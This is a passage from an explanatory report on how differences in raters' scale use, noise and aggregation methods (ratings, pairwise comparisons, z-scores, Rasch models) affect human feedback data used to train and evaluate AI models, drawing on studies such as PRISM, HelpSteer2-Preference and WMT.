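A person's scores can also fail to track severity because the person answers differently from one occasion to the next. To allow for this, the formula for scale use needs another term:

r = b + a·s + e

The noise e changes from one rating to the next because of inattention, a slip of the hand or a passing mood. If it is equally likely to raise or lower a rating, it averages out over many ratings. A person's shift and stretch do not average out, because they stay the same across that person's ratings.

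PRISM includes some accidental repetitions that help show how noisy the ratings are. In 40 cases, two or more people rated the same reply to the same message, and the gap between their highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. In 44 cases, one person rated identical replies, and the gap averaged 5.8 points. In nearly all of these 44 cases, two models had happened to give the same reply in the same conversation, so both sliders were on the screen and were easy to set to the same height. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that most of the variation comes from differences between people.

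Ratings on separate occasions can be much less stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that training data may not reflect genuine preferences, found a PRISM participant who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They examined 44 such repetitions with gaps of at least 15 points. In 25, they judged that the content gave the person no real basis for a preference. In another 14, the person had probably applied different considerations each time. One participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected cases with large gaps, so the examples illustrate kinds of inconsistency but don't show how common it is.

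Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

To find out whether inconsistency affects the final verdicts, the researchers calculated a ratio for each person, comparing how much their ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Shift and stretch don't change the ratio because each person serves as their own baseline. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were on average 13.19 points lower than those of the more consistent half.

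According to the paper's summary, filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points. The detailed results support a smaller effect on the average. The more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half differ by 13.19 points, so if both halves supply equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts therefore depend on who is on the panel, whichever half a company removes.

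The ratio may also label careful raters as inconsistent. A rater who thinks everything in a theme is very harmful will give similar ratings throughout it and look consistent. A rater who judges each prompt by its details may call one question about privacy harmless and another dangerous, so their ratings will vary more and average lower, like those of the raters the researchers call inconsistent and permissive. Removing such people would make the remaining ratings stricter on average, but not more reliable.

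Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, although the analysis included only 97 people, so small effects could have gone undetected. This is some evidence that filters for consistency won't remove whole groups. These filters also won't correct group differences in scale use, because a rater can be perfectly consistent while adding ten points to everything or always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" where the company meant "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions cannot reveal such differences in interpretation.

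Noise can still look like a difference in scale use when some groups have more careless raters. Suppose 20% of a group move the slider at random, so their ratings average 50. If the others rate a good reply 80 and a bad one 20, the group's averages will be 74 and 26. The difference between the replies shrinks from 60 points to 48, as it would if everyone had a stretch of 0.8. Repeating questions can distinguish the two cases, because careless raters will contradict themselves.

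### From ratings to models, and from one scale to another

Differences between groups' ratings can carry over into a model trained on them. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models separately on feedback from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the fine-tuned models' answers.

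Models trained on feedback from liberals scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on feedback from conservatives. Models trained on feedback from white participants outscored those trained on feedback from Black participants by a similar margin. Models trained on women's feedback scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

Conservative and Black participants rated the replies as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. These participants may have approved of replies that stricter raters rejected, and the models may have learned to produce more of them. This could happen if the groups use the scale differently and training treats every rating above a fixed point as approval, or if the groups differ in what they regard as emotionally aware. The scores also depend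 on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness, which agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. Its standard could still be closer to one group's than to another's.

Toxicity also fell more when the training ratings had more categories. Training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged the same ratings into three categories and 0.198 when they used two. People rated only on the five-point scale, so the result shows what is lost by simplifying the data afterward, not how people rate when they have fewer options. Some of the loss in the two-category version may be due to its smaller data set, which left out all neutral ratings.

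In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items included summaries, possibly toxic statements and answers to open-ended questions. Raters could use fractions, so someone who gave 3.5 out of 5 could give the equivalent 7 out of 10. The researchers compared the students' average ratings with the models' using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of ratings are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one set is consistently higher.

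| Scale | Agreement between all 12 people and the models | Six men and the models | Six women and the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

The items and the raters were the same throughout, so the scale seems to have changed how people or models turned a judgement into a number. A 7 out of 10 may not mean the same as a 3.5 out of 5, even from the same person. A company that converts ratings from different scales by multiplication could therefore create a difference between data sets. If it had used one scale in Europe and another in Asia, that difference would look cultural.

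The men's agreement with the models and with one another fell more on the 0–10 scale than the women's did. This difference deserves little weight because each group had only six people, so one or two unusual raters could be responsible. The scale with the highest agreement also varied with the task. For open-ended questions it was 0–10 (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5), the reverse of the overall result.

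### The same music in three countries

The closest study to a direct test uses AI-generated music. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) played clips from a common set to 104 people in Argentina, 117 in Italy and 140 in Japan. A music model had produced the clips from prompts for sweet, sour, bitter and salty music. Each listener gave 36 ratings, from 1 to 5, for how well words for tastes, emotions and temperatures fitted the clips. The researchers also calculated each person's average across all 36 ratings, as an index of acquiescence, and the share of answers at the ends of the scale.

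Ratings differed substantially between the countries. The researchers then subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided the result by the spread of those ratings. After this adjustment, they could no longer detect an overall difference between countries, and they concluded that much of the apparent difference was due to scale use. The analysis cannot establish this, because subtracting the averages gives every person, and so every country, an average of zero. The difference would also have disappeared if Japanese listeners really heard less taste and emotion in the music.

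One remaining difference is more informative because shift and stretch can't explain it. Listeners in Italy and Japan mostly heard rough, dissonant clips as sour, whereas listeners in Argentina heard them as bitter. Shift and stretch don't change which of two words a listener rates higher. The Argentine listeners may have perceived the music differently, or the Spanish words may have slightly different associations from the Italian and Japanese ones.

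Spanio and colleagues would have needed calibration questions to determine what caused the overall difference. These are questions whose true answer is the same in all three countries, such as how loud a plain tone is. Researchers do not appear to have published a study in which people from different groups rated the same AI outputs and also answered such questions.

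## Does asking for comparisons instead of ratings solve the problem?

Suppose that a person whose ratings follow the formula r = b + a·s sees two answers, X and Y. Their ratings differ by

r_X − r_Y = a·(s_X − s_Y)

The shift b cancels out. The stretch a is positive, so it changes the size of the difference but not its sign. People who feel the same about X and Y will therefore pick the same answer, however generously or cautiously they rate. A direct choice also reveals preferences that rounding would hide. For example, someone who uses only 0, 5 and 10 may rate both answers 5 but still prefer one.

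Comparisons remove some of the effect of expectations too. Ben, who has no doctor, gave an 8 to the medical answer that Ana gave a 4. If each saw a second answer, they would judge both by their own standard, so a low standard alone would not change which one they picked.

For one person choosing between two outputs, then, the problem of shift and stretch is solved. But developers pool choices from many people. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula shows that the gap between two reward scores depends only on p, the probability that a rater prefers X:

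R(X) − R(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is 0 if half of the raters choose X and about 1 if 73% do. How strongly they feel affects the gap only if it changes the share who choose X.

### What a vote leaves out

In the earlier example, A's members are 1.5 points more satisfied with X than with Y, and B's members are 2.5 points more satisfied with Y than with X. If the groups are equal in size and everyone picks their favourite, the votes tie, although Y satisfies people more on average. Average ratings did worse in that example, because B's stretch of 0.5 gave X the higher average. When the groups' stretches differ less, ratings can do better than votes. The table shows how large group A has to be before each method selects X.

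| Method | X wins if A's share of raters exceeds |
|---|---|
| Average felt satisfaction | 62.5% |
| Average rating, B's stretch 0.8 | 57.1% |
| Average rating, B's stretch 0.5 | 45.5% |
| Majority of choices | 50% |

If B's stretch is 0.8, ratings select the less satisfying system only when A's share is between 57.1% and 62.5%. Choices select it whenever A's share is between 50% and 62.5%, because a vote counts the same whether the voter gains 2.5 points or 1.5. In this example, ratings select the wrong system over a narrower range of shares than choices do whenever B's stretch is between 0.6 and 1.

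Real choices carry a little more information, since people who are nearly indifferent choose less consistently. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with satisfaction in place of the reward scores, 82% of A would choose X and 92% of B would choose Y. If the groups were the same size, Y would win 55% of the votes. But Y would also win 55% if everyone preferred it by only 0.2 points. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that such percentages generally cannot identify the output with the highest average satisfaction. Careless raters also choose inconsistently, so a group with many of them will look indifferent.

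Consistent choices can make a small improvement look as important as a large one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

Comparisons also don't measure how satisfied people are. If one group's satisfaction is 2 with X and 3 with Y, and another's is 8 and 9, both groups choose Y. No number of comparisons between X and Y would show that both systems serve the first group badly.

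A developer can let raters reject both responses but then leave those rejections out of the training data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" but excluded those cases from the data. If one group chose that option more often than others, the training data would not show it.

### Ranking in surveys across countries

*Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) compared the two formats using surveys of students in 16 countries. The 1,965 undergraduates, surveyed between 2001 and 2003, rated the importance of 18 features of an ideal job on five-point scales. The 1,714 MBA students, surveyed in 2005 and 2006, rated 29 features on seven-point scales. They also read short management scenarios, such as one in which a superior makes a mistake in front of clients, and ranked the best three of seven solutions.

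Longer scales reduced the differences in response style between countries but did not remove them. With seven points instead of five, the test statistic for national differences was 69% lower for midpoint answers and 43% lower for extreme answers, but only 28% lower for the share of answers on the positive side of the scale. Some of the change could come from surveying different students.

Ranking removes these response styles by definition, since a ranking has no midpoint or ends and offers nothing to agree with. Harzing and colleagues grouped countries by the similarity of their answers to test whether ranking also gave more meaningful results. The United States was closest to Ireland and Canada in the rankings, much as in GLOBE, an earlier study of national cultures, but closest to Malaysia in the ratings. This is some evidence that the rankings were more meaningful, but the students ranked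 management decisions and rated job features, so the topic may explain some of the difference. GLOBE also relied partly on agree–disagree scales.

Ranking seemed to reduce the effect of language too. Students received the questionnaire in English or in their own language, and national differences were usually smaller in English. This reduction in national differences was significant for 72% of the questions with five-point scales and 69% of those with seven-point scales, but for only 25% of the ranked solutions. But the average reduction was almost the same for rankings (31%) and seven-point ratings (32%). Part of ranking's apparent advantage may be due to the different statistical tests used for the two formats.

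Ranking also has drawbacks. It takes more attention than rating, and people struggle to rank more than a handful of options, which is why the students ranked only three. Researchers can run fewer kinds of statistical analysis on the results. Harzing and colleagues also consider ranking less suitable for performance appraisals, in which a manager judges one person's work by itself. Most chatbot users similarly see only one reply, so to get a comparison, a company has to generate a second reply and persuade the user to read both.

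### Do people rate and choose alike?

Ratings and choices don't seem to measure the same thing, because they often disagree about the same answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators could give two answers equal ratings or call them equal when choosing. Across 500 pairs that people judged, the two formats disagreed in about 59% of cases.

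Most of these disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. People also disagreed within a single format. When a fourth annotator compared the same answers, their choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Much of the 59% may therefore come from ordinary noise and close calls.

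The format still affected which system appeared best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca replies. People compared the selected replies with those of a reference model. Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the rating-trained model and 45.1% with the choice-trained model. When people rated the replies instead, the gains were about 5 points for the rating-trained model and 4 for the choice-trained one, so the choice-trained model no longer had an advantage.

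HelpSteer2-Preference matches the two kinds of feedback more closely, because the same annotators gave both. They rated each of two answers on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this feedback and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

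| Feedback used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Choices without strength | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Neither ratings nor comparisons were clearly better, and combining them scored highest, reaching 94.1 after a further adjustment. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons captured differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to record. Ratings gave scores a fixed meaning. The rating-trained model's scores mostly stayed between 0 ("not helpful") and 4 ("perfectly helpful"), while the best combined model's scores, which like other Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed level, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

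Ratings and choices also agreed far better than in the earlier experiment, with a correlation of 0.90 between strength of preference and difference in ratings. This is partly because the same people gave both in one session. Wang and colleagues also averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair, which removed outliers.

In cleaning the data, the researchers dropped 10% of the pairs because the preferences were too far apart, and excluded another 22% from training because the average preference rounded to zero. A pair like X and Y, on which two groups hold opposite views, could easily be removed instead of counting as a tie. RewardBench scores would not show the loss, because each pair in the benchmark has one designated correct choice and the scores do not compare groups of raters.

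### Pooled choices work like an election

When there are more than two outputs to rank, pooling people's comparisons applies a voting rule that developers may not know they are using. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training on choices from differing people ranks outputs by their Borda count. In a Borda count, an option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

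*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people ranking three colours, which could equally be three answers to one prompt. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins even though three of the five people prefer blue to red, and blue would win if green were removed. The choice of weaker outputs to include in the comparisons can therefore determine which of the stronger ones receives the higher reward.

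Red may still be the better choice for the group. Two invented sets of satisfaction scores, both consistent with these rankings, lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Three people: blue, red, green | Two people: red, green, blue | Average for red | Average for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 9, 8, 5 | 9, 5, 2 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| Second case | 9, 4, 3 | 7, 6, 5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

In the first case, blue's supporters like red almost as much, while the other two people dislike blue. In the second, blue's supporters care a great deal and the others hardly mind. Every comparison has the same outcome in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can choose correctly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always rank outputs by average satisfaction, even with unlimited comparisons.

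The Borda count in effect scores each output by the share of other outputs that a person likes less, rather than by how satisfied the person is with it. This removes shift, stretch and any other distortion that preserves the person's order of preference. It also gives every rater equal weight, which is both a statistical and a moral choice.

A minority with a lot at stake can lose under this rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose one point of satisfaction when it mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain eight. Average satisfaction rises by 0.8 points, but the students vote four to one against mentioning them. Training on accurate satisfaction scores would favour mentioning the grants. Training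 on ratings would too, unless the low-income students' stretch was less than half that of the high-income students.

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, comparisons and average satisfaction generally rank outputs in the same order if individual departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every output. This condition is more plausible when raters make occasional mistakes about a shared standard than when an answer helps one group and harms another.

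Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several people's choices to a majority label before training, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Keeping all the votes may not be enough, since *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score gaps between two responses whether annotators agreed or disagreed about them, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label.

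Developers can learn more from comparisons if they record who made them. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one choice per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. With two choices per person, and some assumptions about how preferences are structured, researchers can recover the mix of preferences in the population.

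### Asking how much better

One way to recover the strength of preferences is to ask for it, as HelpSteer2-Preference did. The answer then depends on a·(s_X − s_Y), the rating difference at the start of this section. The shift still cancels out, but the stretch affects the answer again, so people with an extreme response style may say "much better" where others would say "slightly better".

Differences in how groups use strength labels can directly affect training. In the most successful method that Wang and colleagues tried, a "better" counts twice as much as a "slightly better", and a "much better" counts three times as much. Suppose that A's members call their 1.5-point preference for X "much better", while B's members call their 2.5-point preference for Y only "better". If the groups are the same size, X receives three-fifths of the total weight and ends up with the higher reward score.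 Without the strength labels, X and Y would have tied.

Another method, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, turns the rater's stated strength of preference into a margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar margin and by default spaces the strength labels equally, so the same label produces the same margin regardless of who gave it.

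Many developers avoid the problem by ignoring how strongly people prefer one response over another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the most common practice is to keep only which response was preferred, and reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefits were diminishing. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, found that counting strong and weak preferences separately did not change the ranking of models, so its evaluations count them alike. That ranking pooled all annotators, so it cannot show whether strength would matter for groups with opposing preferences.

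Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. In a separate test with whole models that differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts selected the model that the person preferred overall in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. This is good evidence that stated amounts help to weigh one person's preferences against each other. The amounts are harder to compare between people, because a dollar may mean less to someone rich and the payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divided each person's amounts by that person's own standard deviation, but this also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

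*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces numerical ratings by showing a rater two pairs of outputs and asking in which pair their preference is stronger. A rater who stretches the scale multiplies both differences by the same factor, so the stretching cannot change the answer. The labels in the experiments came from AI evaluators, so it remains uncertain how reliably people can make these judgements. Even perfect answers would only rank the strength of each person's preferences against that person's other preferences. If group B's members cared twice as much as group A's about every difference between outputs, both groups could still answer every question identically.

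## What does per-rater normalization correct, and what does it remove?

Per-rater normalization rescales the numbers people give based on each rater's other ratings, whereas comparisons discard those numbers. After normalization, a 7 from someone who usually gives 5 counts for more than a 7 from someone who usually gives 8.

The simplest version subtracts a rater's average, r̄, from each of their ratings:

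r − r̄

A z-score also divides by the standard deviation of the rater's ratings:

z = (r − r̄) / SD(r)

If a person's ratings follow r = b + a·s, the z-score removes both the shift and the stretch. Let m be the average of the person's felt satisfaction over everything they rated, and v its standard deviation. Their ratings then have an average of b + a·m and a standard deviation of a·v, so

z = (b + a·s − b − a·m) / (a·v) = (s − m) / v

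Both a and b cancel, leaving each person's satisfaction relative to their own average, in units of their own spread. A person whom every system serves well therefore has the same average z-score, zero, as a person whom every system serves badly.

### Equal z-scores for unequal satisfaction

Suppose a member of group A rates three replies, a member of group B rates three others, and both use the scale in the same way.

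| | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ratings | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
| B's ratings | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| A's z-scores | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| B's z-scores | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |

The original ratings correctly showed that A was much more satisfied, but the z-scores show no difference. A reward model trained on the z-scores would learn to score the reply B rated 4 as highly as the one A rated 9. Subtracting each rater's average without dividing by the spread would also remove the difference here.

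If B were instead a strict rater who felt the same as A, the z-scores would be right and the original ratings misleading. The six ratings alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

Normalization can also hide which of two systems is better. In the earlier example of systems X and Y, group A's satisfaction was 8 with X and 6.5 with Y, while group B's was 4 with X and 6.5 with Y. B's stretch of 0.5 gave X the higher average rating.

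| Measure | X | Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average felt satisfaction | 6 | 6.5 | Y ahead by 0.5 |
| Average rating | 6.25 | 6.125 | X ahead by 0.125 |
| Average after subtracting each rater's mean | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | X ahead by 0.125 |
| Average z-score | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Subtracting each rater's mean does not change the comparison between the systems, because everyone rated both and any tendency to rate high or low already cancelled out. With only two ratings per person, the z-score is 1 for the higher rating and −1 for the lower one, however far apart they are, so the z-scores show only which system each person rated higher.

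More ratings can solve this problem. Suppose both groups also rate a third system, W, with which A's satisfaction is 4 and B's is 8. Each group's satisfaction now takes the values 4, 6.5 and 8, and Y's average z-score is 0.30 higher than X's, which is the correct order. Normalization requires raters' satisfaction to have the same average and spread over everything they rate, but they can still disagree about particular outputs, as the groups do here about X and W.

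Ratings from people who use only one system need a different baseline. If each user in an A/B test sees one version, and the company subtracts each user's average rating during the test, both versions will average exactly zero. The company could instead subtract the average of each user's ratings before the test. Lasting shifts would then cancel out, leaving the change in each user's ratings, although users with a larger stretch would still count for more.

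### Z-scores in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long used z-scores. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe the procedure at WMT, a yearly conference where translation systems compete. Raters score translated sentences by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The organizers convert these scores to z-scores, using the average and standard deviation of each rater's scores or of the scores in each batch of 100 to 200 sentences, and then average the z-scores for each system.

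In 2022, WMT had all the raters for some language pairs score the same set of about 100 sentences. One English–Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Since the sentences were the same, this rater was probably lenient. A z-score is a suitable correction if the rater agrees with the others about which translations are better.

Other habits remained after normalization. One rater put nearly all scores close to 33, 67 or 100, near labelled marks on the slider. Another used only five values, all between 83 and 87. The second rater's standard deviation works out to about 0.8 points, so a z-score turns a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations. Knowles and Lo cite earlier work in which one point was about six pixels on the screen. Dividing by such a small standard deviation can therefore make an accidental movement of the slider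 look like a strong opinion.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested whether normalization makes rankings of translation systems more repeatable. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors that a formula converted to scores. They then drew many smaller studies from these ratings to check how often all the significant differences in one study had the same direction in another.

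Z-scores gave the most repeatable rankings, but the gain was often modest when one rater judged every system's translation of the same document, because a strict rater then affects all the systems alike. The gain was larger when different raters judged different systems, or when a few raters did most of the rating. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because normalization helps most in studies that don't follow their other advice. Even so, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows their example and normalizes its expert scores.

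Repeatable rankings may still be wrong. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a method that reduces variation could also move the ranking away from the true one. They explain that giving all raters the same average makes sense only if one trusts them equally.

Later changes at WMT weakened the case for giving every rater the same average. In 2018 the organizers tried to include every system equally in each batch. From 2019, raters saw sentences in the context of a document, and the organizers often left the mix of systems in a batch to chance. A rater who receives mostly good translations will have a high average, and z-scoring will lower those translations' scores. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) used simulations based on real data to show that the presence of unusually good or bad systems could change the rankings.

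### When ratings can identify a shift

If raters A and B both have a stretch of 1, their average ratings differ by

(b_A − b_B) + (m_A − m_B)

where the first bracket is the difference in shift and the second is the difference in average satisfaction. To find the difference in shift, a researcher has to make the second bracket zero. The raters must therefore score the same outputs, or random samples from the same pool. The outputs must also be equally good for both of them, at least on average.

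A researcher can compare two raters who scored no outputs in common if other raters link them. If A and B both score some outputs, and B and C both score some others, the researcher can use B to estimate how strict A is relative to C. Without such links, a group of strict raters who judged good outputs will look the same as a group of lenient raters who judged bad ones.

Translation roughly meets the requirement of equal quality, because a mistranslated sentence is wrong for nearly every reader. But Knowles and Lo note that the ideal translation in one dialect may be an error in another.

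Users' satisfaction ratings of their own conversations usually meet neither requirement. Users write their own prompts, so two people rarely rate the same reply. In PRISM, this happened in only 40 cases. A company could show one user's conversation to other raters, but those raters would be judging an answer to someone else's problem.

The same answer can be worth more to one person than to another. In the invented example of Ana and Ben, two of the four points between their ratings reflected how much more the answer helped Ben. A method that assumed the answer was equally good for both would attribute all four points to Ben rating more generously. Calibration questions are meant to avoid this mistake.

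### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing has a long-established method for estimating the strictness of raters from overlapping judgements. The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, describes the odds that a rater chooses category k on a scale rather than the category just below it:

ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the question, ρ the rater's severity and τ_k the threshold for moving up to category k. Suppose θ is 1 and both δ and τ_k are 0. Between category k and the one below it, a rater will choose k 73% of the time if their severity is 0, 50% if it is 1, and 27% if it is 2.

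In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to summaries that OpenAI had collected. Nineteen sources, including language models and human writers, summarized news articles, and 15 trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The researchers gave each rater separate thresholds. A rater who keeps to the middle of the scale has widely spread thresholds, because that rater gives the highest or lowest scores only to exceptionally good or bad summaries.

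Some raters were consistently lenient and others mostly strict. One strict rater also kept to the middle of the scale for many of the sources. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking. In the raw averages, T5 did best among the trained models, followed by one trained on summaries of the same kind of article. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback, one of which had been scored by strict raters, ranked above both, and above the human-written summaries.

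The finding that raters differed is more secure than the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a version with all the sources as a factor. Separate fits can have different zero points, and the paper does not describe how the researchers made them comparable. Many summaries also had only one rater, and the raters' estimated severity varied from source to source. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

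*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a much larger data set, which gives the model a firmer basis. In it, 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 200 people rated each of 70 reference comments, so there was plenty of overlap in what the raters scored. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the human scores for comments and questions fixed and estimated the severity of nine language models.

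In this study, a severe rater is one who is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily. But one severity estimate per model was not enough, because severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. When the researchers added a term for this effect, 82 of the 126 estimates differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity implied, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more severe.

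Such extra terms can show that raters disagree about particular outputs. If group B prefers Y to X and group A prefers X to Y, a model with only one severity per rater will fit badly, and a researcher can see the disagreement in the errors. But if B's members are less satisfied with every output, the Rasch model will fit well, and their lower satisfaction will appear only as higher severity estimates.

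The extra terms don't explain the disagreement either. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier research which found that people label comments differently when the comments target their own group. The model can measure how much stricter or more lenient those people are, but it can't show whether they are biased or have noticed something other raters missed.

### When the scale is not linear

Z-scores assume that a person's ratings rise evenly with satisfaction. Ranks require only that ratings rise when satisfaction does, so they can also correct for someone who uses the top of the scale differently from the bottom.

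Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used a rank method on ratings of 113,898 texts in which AI models assessed edited images. Trained raters scored each text from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The scores were not normally distributed, so the researchers replaced each one with its position among all the scores that the same rater gave. If P(x) is the share of a rater's scores at x or below, a score of x becomes

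P(x − 1) + [P(x) − P(x − 1)] / 2

which is the midpoint of the range of percentiles that the score covers. The researchers averaged these percentiles over the raters and converted the result to the corresponding point on a normal curve. Two invented raters show what the first step does.

| Score | Strict rater: share of scores | Strict rater: percentile | Lenient rater: share of scores | Lenient rater: percentile |
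|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5 | 0% | – |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 45 | 15% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 72.5 | 30% | 35 |
| 5 | 15% | 92.5 | 50% | 75 |

The lenient rater's 5 now counts about the same as the strict rater's 4. In a test, the raters' scores agreed slightly better under this method than as raw scores or z-scores.

The method still assumes that all the raters judged outputs of similar quality, which is reasonable here because the same raters scored every text. For ordinary users, it has the same flaw as z-scores. If one user receives a hundred excellent replies and another receives a hundred poor ones, the method ranks each user's worst reply equally low.

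Before converting the scores, Chen, Xu and colleagues excluded one rater who gave mostly high scores with little variation. That may be sensible for a trained rater assessing a wide range of texts, but an ordinary user who gives 5 to everything might be satisfied.

Ranks also lose the size of the differences between outputs. Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, puts the ranks back on a common numerical scale. If two people rate a film 9, but one usually gives between 3 and 7 and the other gives 9 to half of all films and 10 to the rest, the film is exceptional for the first person and in the bottom half for the second. Raban's method finds the percentile of each rating and replaces the rating with the average of what all users give at that percentile. It then averages the replacements for each film and rescales the results again.

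Raban proves that the plain average of ratings can converge on the wrong value even with unlimited raters, while the new method converges on the right one. The model assumes that each item has a true quality, determined by the consensus of the population, and the proof treats this as the right value. That may suit a film site that needs one score for each film, but a single score for the whole population can't show whether a minority is less satisfied than everyone else.

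Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that ratings can be informative beyond the order in which each person ranks items, even when rating scales can have any shape. Many researchers have assumed the opposite. In the paper's simplest case, two reviewers are each randomly assigned one of two items to score, so there are no rankings to use. Each reviewer's scale can have any shape as long as better items get higher scores.

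Always choosing the item with the higher score may be no better than guessing. Suppose two items are worth 6 and 4, and two reviewers score one each. One reviewer reports the item's true value, and the other adds four points. If the accurate reviewer gets the better item, it scores 6 and the worse item scores 8. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, it scores 10 and the worse item scores 4. The generous reviewer's item scores higher both times, so the choice is right half of the time.

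The two gaps are different, though. The higher score is wrong when the gap is 2 and right when it is 6. This is no accident, because both reviewers would score the better item above the worse one. Whenever the higher score is misleading under one assignment, the gap is larger under the other assignment, where the higher score is correct. Wang and Shah therefore choose the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap g:

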